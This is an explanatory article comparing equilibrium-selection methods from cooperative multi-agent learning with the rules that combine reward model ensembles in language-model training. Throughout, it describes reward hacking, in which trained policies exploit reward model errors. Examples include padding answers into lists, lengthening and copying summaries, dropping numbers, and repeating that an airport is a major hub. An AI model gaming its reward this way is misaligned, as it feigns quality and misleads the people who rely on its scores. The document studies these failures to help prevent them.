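# Equilibrium Selection Methods from Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning, Applied to Reward Model Ensembles

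## Cooperative agents and reward model ensembles

Equilibrium selection concerns which stable outcome a group of agents reaches when a game has more than one. Game theorists have long studied it, and it became a practical problem in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. These agents often settle on a joint behaviour that is safe but inferior. Most methods developed to prevent this have each learner give bad outcomes less weight than good ones, because a bad outcome may be due to a teammate's mistake.

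Reward model ensembles come from a different branch of machine learning. Developers often train large language models with a reward model, a second model that scores responses in place of a person. An ensemble is a set of reward models used together to train one policy (the model in training, seen as a rule that gives probabilities to responses). The members disagree, so the developer needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns their scores into one reward. Some of these rules are cautious and can give an excellent response a low reward because a single member scored it badly. This is much like the team that settles for the safe option, which raises the question of whether the remedies for teams would also work on ensembles.

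### Teams that share one reward

In a common-payoff game, each player chooses an action without seeing the others' choices, and all players then receive the same reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines the field by this shared reward. Players have no motive to cheat, and the only difficulty is that none of them controls the outcome alone.

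A Nash equilibrium is a joint choice in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. When all players receive the same payoff, the Pareto-optimal equilibrium is the one with the highest payoff in the table. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state both definitions for policies, using expected return instead of the payoff of a single action.

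Two kinds of learning algorithm matter here. Q-learning keeps a running estimate Q(a) of what each action is worth. In a game that the players simply repeat, with no changing situation to keep track of, the update after taking action a and receiving reward r is

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)],

where the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new result moves the estimate. Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. They do so in proportion to the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one less.

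The simplest way to apply either algorithm to a team is to have each agent run its own copy and treat its teammates as part of the environment. Researchers call these agents independent learners. An independent learner cannot tell whether a low reward resulted from its own bad action or a teammate's mistake.

### The Climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a small game that researchers still use to expose this weakness. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

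| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, (A, A), which pays 11, and (B, B), which pays 7. Only (A, A) is Pareto-optimal. A player who switches actions alone gets −30 or 0 from (A, A), and −30, 0 or 6 from (B, B).

If player 2 is new to the game and chooses at random, row A earns an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or −6.33, while row B earns −7.67 and row C earns 3.67. If player 1 chooses at random, columns A, B and C earn player 2 averages of −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Both players therefore drift towards C and stop considering A before either has had a fair chance to find the 11.

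The pair does not stay at (C, C), because that cell is not an equilibrium. If player 1 keeps playing C, player 2 can raise the payoff from 5 to 6 by switching to B. Player 1 can then raise it to 7 by also switching to B. Claus and Boutilier observed their Q-learners make these two switches over about 2,500 rounds and stop at (B, B). They also proved that such learners reach an equilibrium with near certainty if exploration fades at a suitable rate, but the proof does not establish which one. In a companion game, heavier penalties for a mismatch made the optimal equilibria less likely.

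If player 2 plays A with probability p and splits the rest evenly between B and C, row A earns player 1 an average of 26p − 15 and row C earns 5.5 − 5.5p. A is therefore player 1's best choice only when p exceeds about 0.65. If player 2 starts at p = 1/3, everything player 1 learns before p reaches that threshold pushes player 1 away from A.

This trap is called relative overgeneralization. The learner prefers an action that does fairly well with any partner behaviour over one that is best only with the right partner action. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, trace the term to Wiegand's 2004 work on cooperative coevolution, a method that breeds the parts of a solution separately and tests them in combination. They attribute the problem to the use of averages. A learner that rated each row by the best result it had produced would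 rate the three rows 11, 7 and 6, and would choose A. Such a learner is optimistic, meaning that it gives more weight to higher outcomes, while a pessimistic learner gives more weight to lower ones. But Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an optimistic learner will choose a cell that yields 14 or 0 with equal probability over one that reliably yields 11.

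Claus and Boutilier told each agent what its partner had done, so that it could learn the value of all nine cells separately, but these agents did little better. An agent may know that (A, A) gives a reward of 11 and still avoid A, because it weights each cell's value by how often it expects its partner to play that column.

Policy gradient methods have the same problem, which matters because developers mostly use them to train language models. If both players of the Climbing game choose at random, the average reward is −3.44. The advantages of player 1's actions are then −2.89 for A, −4.22 for B and +7.11 for C, so the first update raises only the probability of C, the safe action. Christianos and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which one player's shift towards the safe action lowers the expected reward of the risky action for the other. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) formally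 analyses the same failure in games with continuous actions. Many algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates how good outcomes are and has access to the whole team's actions during training. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that using such a critic in the Climbing game leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. Changing how the learner treats bad outcomes does change the result. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), a standard algorithm stopped at a local optimum of the Climbing game, while the same algorithm with an optimistic update reached the optimal reward of 11.

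### How a reward model trains a policy

A reward model starts from human comparisons. In the procedure that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe, annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fit it to the annotators' choices. The usual assumption is that

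P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where r is the score. A lead of one point then means that annotators prefer the response about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%.

This formula depends only on differences between scores, so a developer could add ten to every score and the model would fit the comparisons equally well. Such a shift is harmless with one reward model but can cause problems with several. If one member's scores were all ten points too low, it would give the lowest score on nearly every response, and the other members would hardly affect the result under a rule that takes the lowest score. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, therefore put the scores on a common scale before combining them.

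The next step is to train the policy to produce responses with high scores. Developers rarely do this without a brake. They subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of the starting model, and maximize

average score − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Maximizing reward under this penalty has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) bases its analysis on this solution. In practice, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) moves towards it in many small policy gradient steps. Training usually treats each prompt as a separate problem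 with one response as the action, so the setting is close to a repeated game in which the state doesn't change.

The KL penalty is needed because the reward model's score is only a proxy for true quality. Under strong training pressure, a policy may exploit errors in the reward model, so that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is called reward hacking, or overoptimization. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with the standard demonstration, which used a stronger reward model's score as the measure of true quality. That score eventually fell as training against a weaker reward model continued. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show why a weak penalty makes this worse. If a reward model overrates a response, the error contributes a factor of e^(error/λ) to the response's probability under the policy, where λ is the penalty's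 weight, so halving λ squares that factor.

### Five reward models and four responses

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates the comparison with team games. A policy can give any of four responses to a prompt, and five reward models score each one.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
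| Plain | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fools one | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Fools all | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |

"Good" is excellent, but Model 5 wrongly gives it a 2. "Plain" is mediocre, and all five models score it correctly. "Fools one" is poor but exploits a flaw in Model 5. "Fools all" exploits a flaw that all five models share.

If a developer uses Model 1 alone and starts from a model that gives each response a probability of one quarter, the exact solution above yields the following policies as the developer lowers λ.

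| λ | Probability of "good" | Probability of "fools all" | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 27% | 72% | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% | 8.9 | 3.6 |

Light training helps because it moves probability from "fools one" and "plain" to two other responses, one of which is actually good. Heavier training then favors the response that scores 9 over the one that scores 8, even though the one that scores 8 is better. The score rises with each row of the table, but true quality ends lower than it started.

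Model 5 alone would do worse still, because it scores "fools one" highest. The average of the five scores for "fools one" is 3.6, less than the 5 for "plain", so the four sound models outweigh the unsound one. This is the usual argument for an ensemble, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues make it precise: if the members' errors cancel out on average, training on the mean of n reward models approaches the result of training on true quality, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many models.

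That theorem depends heavily on its condition. "Fools all" has an average of 9 and would keep that average with fifty members of the same kind. Afrin and Shihab note that reward models with related training data and architectures can share the errors that optimization finds. An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) supports this for evaluators closely related to reward models, language models that score a solution by their probability of answering "Yes" to a question about it. The reward was the average over four such evaluators, three of them frozen models from other families. It rose more smoothly than the reward from a single evaluator, but with long training it kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, declined.

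A second reason to use several reward models, unrelated to error, is that a developer may have more than one goal. A developer who wants responses to be both helpful and harmless may train a separate model for each. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) cites Meta's LLaMA-2 Chat, which used two reward models in this way. When two such models disagree, both may be right, so a method that treats the lower score as a probable mistake would discard information the developer wanted.

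### Three ways to read an ensemble as a team

No published experiment found so far applies one of the team methods to the members of a reward model ensemble and measures the result. Conclusions about whether the methods transfer therefore rest on how they work and on experiments on related problems. These conclusions also depend on what counts as the teammate, and there are at least three candidates.

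If the policy chooses a row of the example table, a teammate chooses which of the five models scores it, and both receive the number in the cell, then the table is a payoff matrix like that of the Climbing game. Each familiar aggregation rule corresponds to an assumption about the teammate. A teammate who chooses at random gives "good" its mean of 6.8, one who works against the policy gives it the minimum of 2, and one who works with the policy gives it the maximum of 8. Under the minimum, "plain" beats "good", which makes "plain" the counterpart of the safe action C.

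The parallel is weak in two places. First, a player in the Climbing game doesn't know what its partner will do and receives one number per round, whereas a developer with an ensemble can read all five scores at once. The developer is uncertain about the column only by choice, for example by drawing a member at random for each response. Second, the payoff in the Climbing game is the objective itself, so a pair that reaches (A, A) and collects 11 has succeeded, but a high score in the ensemble table doesn't guarantee a good response. The highest score there is the 10 that Model 5 gives to "fools one". Neither side gains by moving away from that cell alone, so it is the game's Pareto-optimal equilibrium by the definitions above. The true quality of "fools one" is 2, the lowest in the table, yet a method that always finds the Pareto-optimal equilibrium would select it.

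**Each model is a player with its own payoff and no moves.** Only the policy acts, and the five scores are the five models' payoffs. Players without moves cannot make coordination mistakes, so a tolerant learner has none to overlook. Pareto optimality is still defined, but the example shows that it helps little when scores are wrong. "Fools all" gives every model a higher payoff than "plain" or "good" does. The only response it does not dominate is "fools one", which Model 5 scores higher. The Pareto-optimal set therefore consists of the two responses that exploit errors. Model 5 also ranks a different response first from the other four models, so this is not a no-conflict game, in which the same joint policies are best for every player.

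The closest published work to this second reading is *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and Yu, 2026), which models each alignment objective as a strategic player that offers incentives, token by token, to one shared language model. The model's behaviour is the equilibrium of these competing offers. Unlike the onlookers in the second reading, these players have moves and opposed interests, and the method works during text generation, without training the policy. The paper is evidence that objectives can be treated as players, but it does not address whether a policy in training should discount low scores.

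Some developers keep training the reward models while the policy trains, using new comparisons of the policy's latest responses. The ensemble then resembles a team of independent learners in one respect. Amato explains that each such learner faces a changing environment because its teammates are changing too, and so does a policy whose reward models change. An early low score may be an error that later training will remove. Researchers saw a case for patience in a very similar situation when they developed the team methods.

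The payoffs still differ, because teammates in a common-payoff game improve by raising the reward they all share, whereas a reward model improves by predicting human comparisons more accurately, which may just as well mean lowering a high score. With further training, Model 5 might raise its score of 2 for "good", but it might equally lower its score of 10 for "fools one". If the developer freezes the models instead, as the first two readings assume, Model 5 will score "good" at 2 throughout training, so being patient with it won't help.

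## Cautious scoring with five reward models

When the reward models are frozen, a developer can guard against a faulty model by scoring responses cautiously where the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of whether this prevents overoptimization in language models. Later papers still use its aggregation rules as standard.

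### The experiment

Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the researchers used a stronger reward model's score as the measure of true quality. This "gold" model had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The researchers also used it, instead of annotators, to label the comparisons for training smaller reward models.

The policy was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. It generated pairs of responses to about 46,000 prompts, and the gold model was used to label the better one in each pair. Human annotators agree with each other only 60–75% of the time, so the researchers also prepared a noisy version of the data with 25% of the pairs mislabelled. They then trained five reward models, each with 44 million parameters in most runs.

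All five members were trained on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Even so, when the researchers optimized against each member alone, some members led to overoptimization and others didn't. Loss on held-out comparisons didn't predict which members would be safe, since the member with the worst loss was one of the safe ones. A developer therefore could not have identified the safe members in advance and discarded the rest.

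The researchers applied optimization pressure in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. The KL distance of the selected responses from the policy's ordinary output is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 8.4 at the largest n they tried, 12,500. The second was training the policy with PPO for 3,000 steps.

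### Three ways to combine the scores

For k members with scores R₁ to R_k, Coste and colleagues compared these rules:

- Mean: m = (R₁ + … + R_k)/k
- Worst case: the lowest of R₁ to R_k
- Uncertainty-weighted: m − λv, where v = [(R₁ − m)² + … + (R_k − m)²]/k is the variance of the scores

Here λ sets the price of disagreement. The weight of the KL penalty, written λ earlier, is β from here on.

The mean is not a cautious rule, because one member can change it a lot. If Model 5 in the example table gave "fools one" a score of 30 instead of 10, the mean for that response would be 7.6, above the 6.8 for "good". The minimum would still be 2. Under the worst-case rule, one member that doesn't overrate a response is enough to keep its reward low. The uncertainty-weighted rule also penalizes such a response, since a lone high score increases the variance.

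### What the cautious rules achieved

In best-of-n sampling, all three rules improved on the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Even the mean improved, so much of the benefit came from using five models rather than from caution. With noisy labels and large n, however, the mean overoptimized and the two cautious rules did not.

Cautious scoring mattered more in PPO. With the smallest reward models (7 million parameters) and noisy labels, the policy trained on the mean beat policies trained on single models in only 50.8% of comparisons, while the worst-case rule won 57.9% and the uncertainty-weighted rule won 59.0%. Neither cautious rule stopped overoptimization completely on its own, but both did when the researchers added a KL penalty with β = 0.01, which didn't noticeably reduce quality. With a single reward model, they needed β = 0.2,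 and the resulting policy was considerably worse.

Disagreement among the members helps explain the difference. During PPO on noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold under the mean but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards responses that only some members overrated. In one crude example of such exploitation, a policy trained on a single reward model was asked for the airport closest to Seattle, named the right one, and then repeated, sentence after sentence, that it was a major hub.

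Ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse. The cautious rules also remained effective when the researchers extended PPO to 10,000 steps. But in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that both cautious rules still led to overoptimization with a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of four. They attribute this to ensemble members overrating the same unfamiliar responses.

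### One formula behind the rules

Coste and colleagues presented their rules as sensible heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived them from a single expression. They treat the reward r of a response as uncertain. In an ensemble, r takes each member's score with equal probability, and E stands for the average over members. To train a policy under a KL penalty of weight β, the developer needs one number to use in place of r. Their answer is

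±β log E[e^(±r/β)],

where both signs are plus for an optimistic developer and minus for a pessimistic one.

The optimistic side follows from the exact solution to training under a KL penalty, which multiplies the starting probability of a response by e^(r/β). If r is uncertain, the developer can average this factor over the members to get E[e^(r/β)]. A single reward R gives the same factor when R = β log E[e^(r/β)]. Hahami and colleagues justify the averaging with Bayes' rule, treating the starting model as a prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood that a response is optimal. The exponential weights high scores more heavily, so R is never below the mean and disagreement raises the reward.

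For the pessimistic side, they imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the members with low scores but pays for departing from equal weights. If p denotes the equal weights and Q the adversary's, the adversary minimizes

E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p).

The minimum occurs when Q is proportional to p × e^(−r/β). Dividing these weights by C = E[e^(−r/β)] makes them sum to one, so log(Q/p) = −r/β − log C. The adversary's penalty, β × KL(Q ‖ p), is then −E_Q[r] − β log C. Adding the expected reward, E_Q[r], leaves −β log C, which is the formula with minus signs.

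All three rules follow from this side. If β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to move any weight, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. In between, the formula expands into

mean − variance/(2β) + further terms,

where the further terms depend on the finer shape of the distribution and vanish if it is normal. Dropping them leaves the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

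This suggests a way to set λ without trial and error, but the experiments did not use it. For the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, the formula gives a λ of 50, but they set λ to values such as 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the policy's penalty and the adversary's only for simplicity, and they acknowledge that the two could differ. They also note that five scores give a poor estimate of the variance, with a relative error of about 71%.

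The worst-case rule remains in use. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to a method that trains policies directly on comparisons, without separate reward models. The paper derives a reward estimate from each of several such policies and takes the lowest.

Optimistic scoring reverses the sign of the variance term, turning it into a bonus for uncertainty. Reinforcement learning has long used such bonuses, called curiosity, to make agents explore. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) turned a curiosity bonus into a penalty. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtracted the network's prediction error from the score, so that unfamiliar responses lost points. In best-of-n sampling on the GSM8K mathematics problems, accuracy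 with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512.

The reversal matters for any optimistic method because a frozen reward model does not correct overestimates. An exploring agent that overestimates an unfamiliar action tries it, receives the real reward and corrects the estimate, but a policy that tries an overrated response receives the same inflated score from the reward model each time.

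### The price of caution

The table below applies the rules to the first three responses of the earlier example, with λ = 0.5 and the matching value β = 1.

| Response | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Uncertainty-weighted | Pessimistic formula | Optimistic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8 | 6.8 | 2 | 3.92 | 3.60 | 7.78 |
| Plain | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fools one | 2 | 3.6 | 2 | −1.52 | 2.22 | 8.39 |

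The mean ranks "good" first. The scores for "good" have a variance of 5.76, so the uncertainty-weighted rule deducts 2.88 and ranks it below "plain", on which the members agree. "Plain" also wins under the minimum and the full pessimistic formula. The optimistic formula does worst because it ranks "fools one" first.

The minimum also gives "good" and "fools one" the same reward, so it cannot distinguish the best response from the worst. If the policy starts with equal probabilities for these three responses, its average true quality is 5. Training with β = 1 raises this average to 7.4 under the mean and 5.8 under the uncertainty-weighted rule. Under the minimum, it stays at 5 because "good" and "fools one" lose the same amount of probability.

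A smaller λ would help here, since "good" wins for any value below about 0.31. But the developer sees only the scores and can't tell from them which member is wrong. The −1.52 for "fools one" has a different cause. It is lower than any member's score, and Hahami and colleagues warn that the uncertainty-weighted approximation can become too pessimistic in this way when β is small.

The preference for "plain" resembles relative overgeneralization in the Climbing game. The minimum favors the safe choice in both cases. In the Climbing game, the worst payoffs of rows A, B and C are −30, −30 and 0, so the minimum selects C. The mean favors the safe choice only in the Climbing game, where the penalties are large enough to outweigh the payoff of 11. Model 5's error lowers the mean for "good" by only 1.2 points. If Model 5 had scored it −8, the mean would have been 4.8, and "plain" would have won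 under the mean too.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that too much pessimism underestimates high-quality policies and so excludes them from training. They partly blame the KL penalty, because it penalizes any policy far from the starting model, good or bad. They instead fine-tune a single reward model to lower the scores of the responses that best-of-n sampling would pick, while still requiring it to predict the human comparisons. On a summarization task, this raised the win rate of best-of-n output against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%, with no KL penalty. Dai and colleagues object that ensemble rules also change the scores of familiar responses, which the reward models could already judge well.

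### Training against every plausible reward

An ensemble protects the policy only against errors on which its members differ. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) replaced the handful of members with an infinite set. The set contains every reward function that has a given correlation, ρ, with a single proxy reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. The new policy must do as well as possible under the worst reward in that set.

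The worst case has an exact formula. With the proxy rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, training maximizes

ρ × P − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − P²),

where P is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. Any reward in the set consists of ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a part uncorrelated with it. The adversary controls the uncorrelated part and makes it low wherever the policy has shifted for reasons that the proxy does not account for.

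In the four-response table, if Model 1 is the proxy and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one quarter, the correlation ρ between Model 1's scores and true quality is about 0.48. The best policy for that ρ gives "good" 37.5%, "plain" 18.75%, "fools one" 0% and "fools all" 43.75%. Its average true quality is 5.25, compared with 4.5 under the reference policy and 4.9 for the best KL-penalty result in the earlier table. However, it still gives "fools all" the highest probability, and the calculation used a correlation that a developer would not know.

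Liu and colleagues prove that the formula gives a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The proof requires that the true reward belong to the set and that the policy take only actions the reference policy sometimes takes. The correlation does not constrain the reward for other actions, so the adversary can make it as low as they like.

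Another experiment tested the method on a language model, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. The starting policy had a true reward of 15.97. An ensemble raised it to 16.12 and the new method to 16.32. An older method, which optimizes the single proxy but penalizes distance from the reference policy, reached 16.51. The older method had an advantage because its penalty had been tuned using the true reward, and the new method did better in the worst case.

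A lower ρ makes training more cautious. In a small simulation where an agent waters tomatoes, the reference policy earned a true reward of 5.96, and training with ρ = 0.4 raised this to 8.24. The reward fell to 0.37 with ρ = 0.9, where training relies too heavily on the proxy, and to 0.13 with ρ = 0.1. Too much caution did about as much damage as too little, and Liu and colleagues have no principled way to choose ρ when the true correlation is unknown.

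## Errors that all the reward models share

Cautious scoring lowers a response's reward only when the members disagree about it. In the example table, all five models give "fools all" a 9, so its mean, median (the middle score) and minimum are all 9, and a variance penalty deducts nothing. Each of these rules ranks it first, although its true quality is 3. How much this matters depends on how often real reward models make the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) investigated this with a more varied set of models than Coste and colleagues had used.

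### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Chance affects both the pretraining of a reward model and its fine-tuning on human comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters).

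The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. Human annotators provided the comparisons for the first two tasks, whereas Coste and colleagues had used a gold model's labels.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when the researchers used them to select responses. When one of these models selected the best of 64 summaries, it gave its selections an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. An unselected summary scored 0.67, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared when a model with different pretraining did the scoring.

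Training the policy with PPO gradually made the reward models' rankings of its responses less correlated, especially under a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining.

### Ensembles with different pretraining

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models, some with members that shared one pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, and others with members that were each pretrained separately. The table gives results for the mean rule, evaluated with a larger reward model. The summary results come from the largest reward models and the assistant results from the smallest. β is the weight of the KL penalty.

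| Source of reward | Best of 64 summaries: win rate over starting policy | Assistant trained with β = 0.05: evaluator's score | Assistant trained with β = 0.025: evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Halving the penalty caused overoptimization in all three cases. The assistant got worse each time, but the decline was far smaller for the ensemble with different pretraining than for the others.

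These figures are probably too favorable. The evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the models it evaluated, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, to compare responses. Ensembles still gave better results than single models by this measure, but it showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

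The minimum did worse than the other rules overall. With the largest models and different pretraining, it won 88.3% of comparisons on summaries, against 90.0% for the mean, and 79.2% against 81.6% on the assistant task. It was slightly ahead only with the smallest models on summaries, at 72.7% against 72.1%. This fits the results of Coste and colleagues, whose clearest gains from caution in PPO came with very small reward models and noisy labels. A rule that guards against one high score is worthwhile when the members are individually unreliable, but with better members the lowest score is more often an underestimate.

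### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways the trained policies had drifted from both the starting policy and the human comparisons. They found five that ensembles did not prevent, even when the reward models in an ensemble had different pretraining.

About 8% of the assistant responses in the comparison data were lists, and annotators had not favored them. After training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. On Reddit posts, training on the ensemble doubled both the length of the policy's summaries and the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. Annotators had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but training exaggerated both. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries of news articles shorter, and they left out numbers. This strategy was so easy to find that ensembles did only slightly better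 than single models on that task, and varying the pretraining made little difference.

One proposed explanation is that ensembles express uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but express too little far from that data, where a policy moves during training. For example, if good summaries in the data are slightly longer than bad ones, a reward model may learn to score longer summaries higher. If the data contains no absurdly long summaries to correct this, every member of the ensemble can extend the same trend to them.

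### Shared pretraining and shared comparisons

Reward models that start from the same language model can share errors that come from it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The paper found a similar difference across ten leading reward models and traced it to the probabilities that the original language models gave to such words. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that reward models slightly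 favor text written by their own base model or its relatives, regardless of the comparisons they were trained on.

Reward models can also share errors because they were trained on the same comparisons. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) measured how prefixes attached to a text affect preferences. Each base model began with its own pattern of bias, but fine-tuning on the same data made the patterns similar. Christian and colleagues found that base models mattered more, but they measured a different kind of bias, so the two results are compatible. An ensemble whose members share both a base model and a dataset can have both kinds of shared error.

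Gaps in the data can also cause shared errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an example in which annotators compare answers that use a web search only with other search answers, and answers from memory only with other answers from memory. Because training constrains only the differences between compared responses, a reward model could add any fixed amount to the score of every search answer and fit the data equally well. Adding ensemble members trained on the same comparisons would not fill this gap.

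The ensembles with different pretraining were still rather uniform, because their members had the same architecture and were pretrained on samples of the same body of text, then trained on the same comparisons.

### The effective number of models

Afrin and Shihab analyse how much an ensemble loses when its members' errors are correlated. Let e₁ to e_J be the errors of J reward models on a response. Across responses, each error has mean zero and variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The ensemble's mean score then has the error ē = (e₁ + … + e_J)/J. Its variance is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

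Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²]/J² = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

If the errors were uncorrelated, the variance would be σ²/J. The effective number of models is the number of uncorrelated models that would give the same variance as the actual ensemble:

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

If five reward models have errors with variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average error has a variance of 0.6σ², so they count as 5/3, or about 1.67, independent models. Fifty such models count as 1.96, and adding more can't raise the count above 1/ρ, which is 2. The models in the example table have unequal variances, so their count is the average variance divided by the variance of the mean. If all four responses are equally likely, the five models count as about 1.5.

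Survey statisticians devised the formula for samples whose members resemble each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied it to nine language models, from seven families, that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, which is much closer to reward modelling, they were equivalent to 1.99.

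Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced their correlation, which averaged 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Kohli's judges were prompted language models that cast votes, not reward models trained to produce scores, but they were more varied than the members of most reward model ensembles.

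### The limits of disagreement as a warning

The uncertainty-weighted rule relies on the variance of the members' scores, which Afrin and Shihab call disagreement, D. They split each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u_j specific to model j. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it cancels when each score is compared with the mean. Only the specific parts contribute to disagreement. If no model is consistently high or low on a prompt, the average disagreement is

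E[D] = σ²(J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

The disagreement and the variance of the mean error add up to exactly σ². For a given σ², any increase in correlation that lowers disagreement therefore raises the variance of the mean error by the same amount, and a developer who watched only the disagreement would think that the ensemble had improved. With five models and σ² = 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 cuts disagreement from 0.8 to 0.08 and increases the variance of the mean error from 0.2 to 0.92.

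The developer cannot correct for this, because σ² depends on true quality, which is not known from the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can identify a shared error. Each score is the sum of the response's true quality and the model's error, so if the quality were higher by some amount h and every model's error were lower by h, the scores would be the same. The five 9s for "fools all" could come from a response of quality 9 that every model scores correctly, or from one of quality 3 that every model overrates by 6, and any aggregation rule would receive the same five numbers in both cases.

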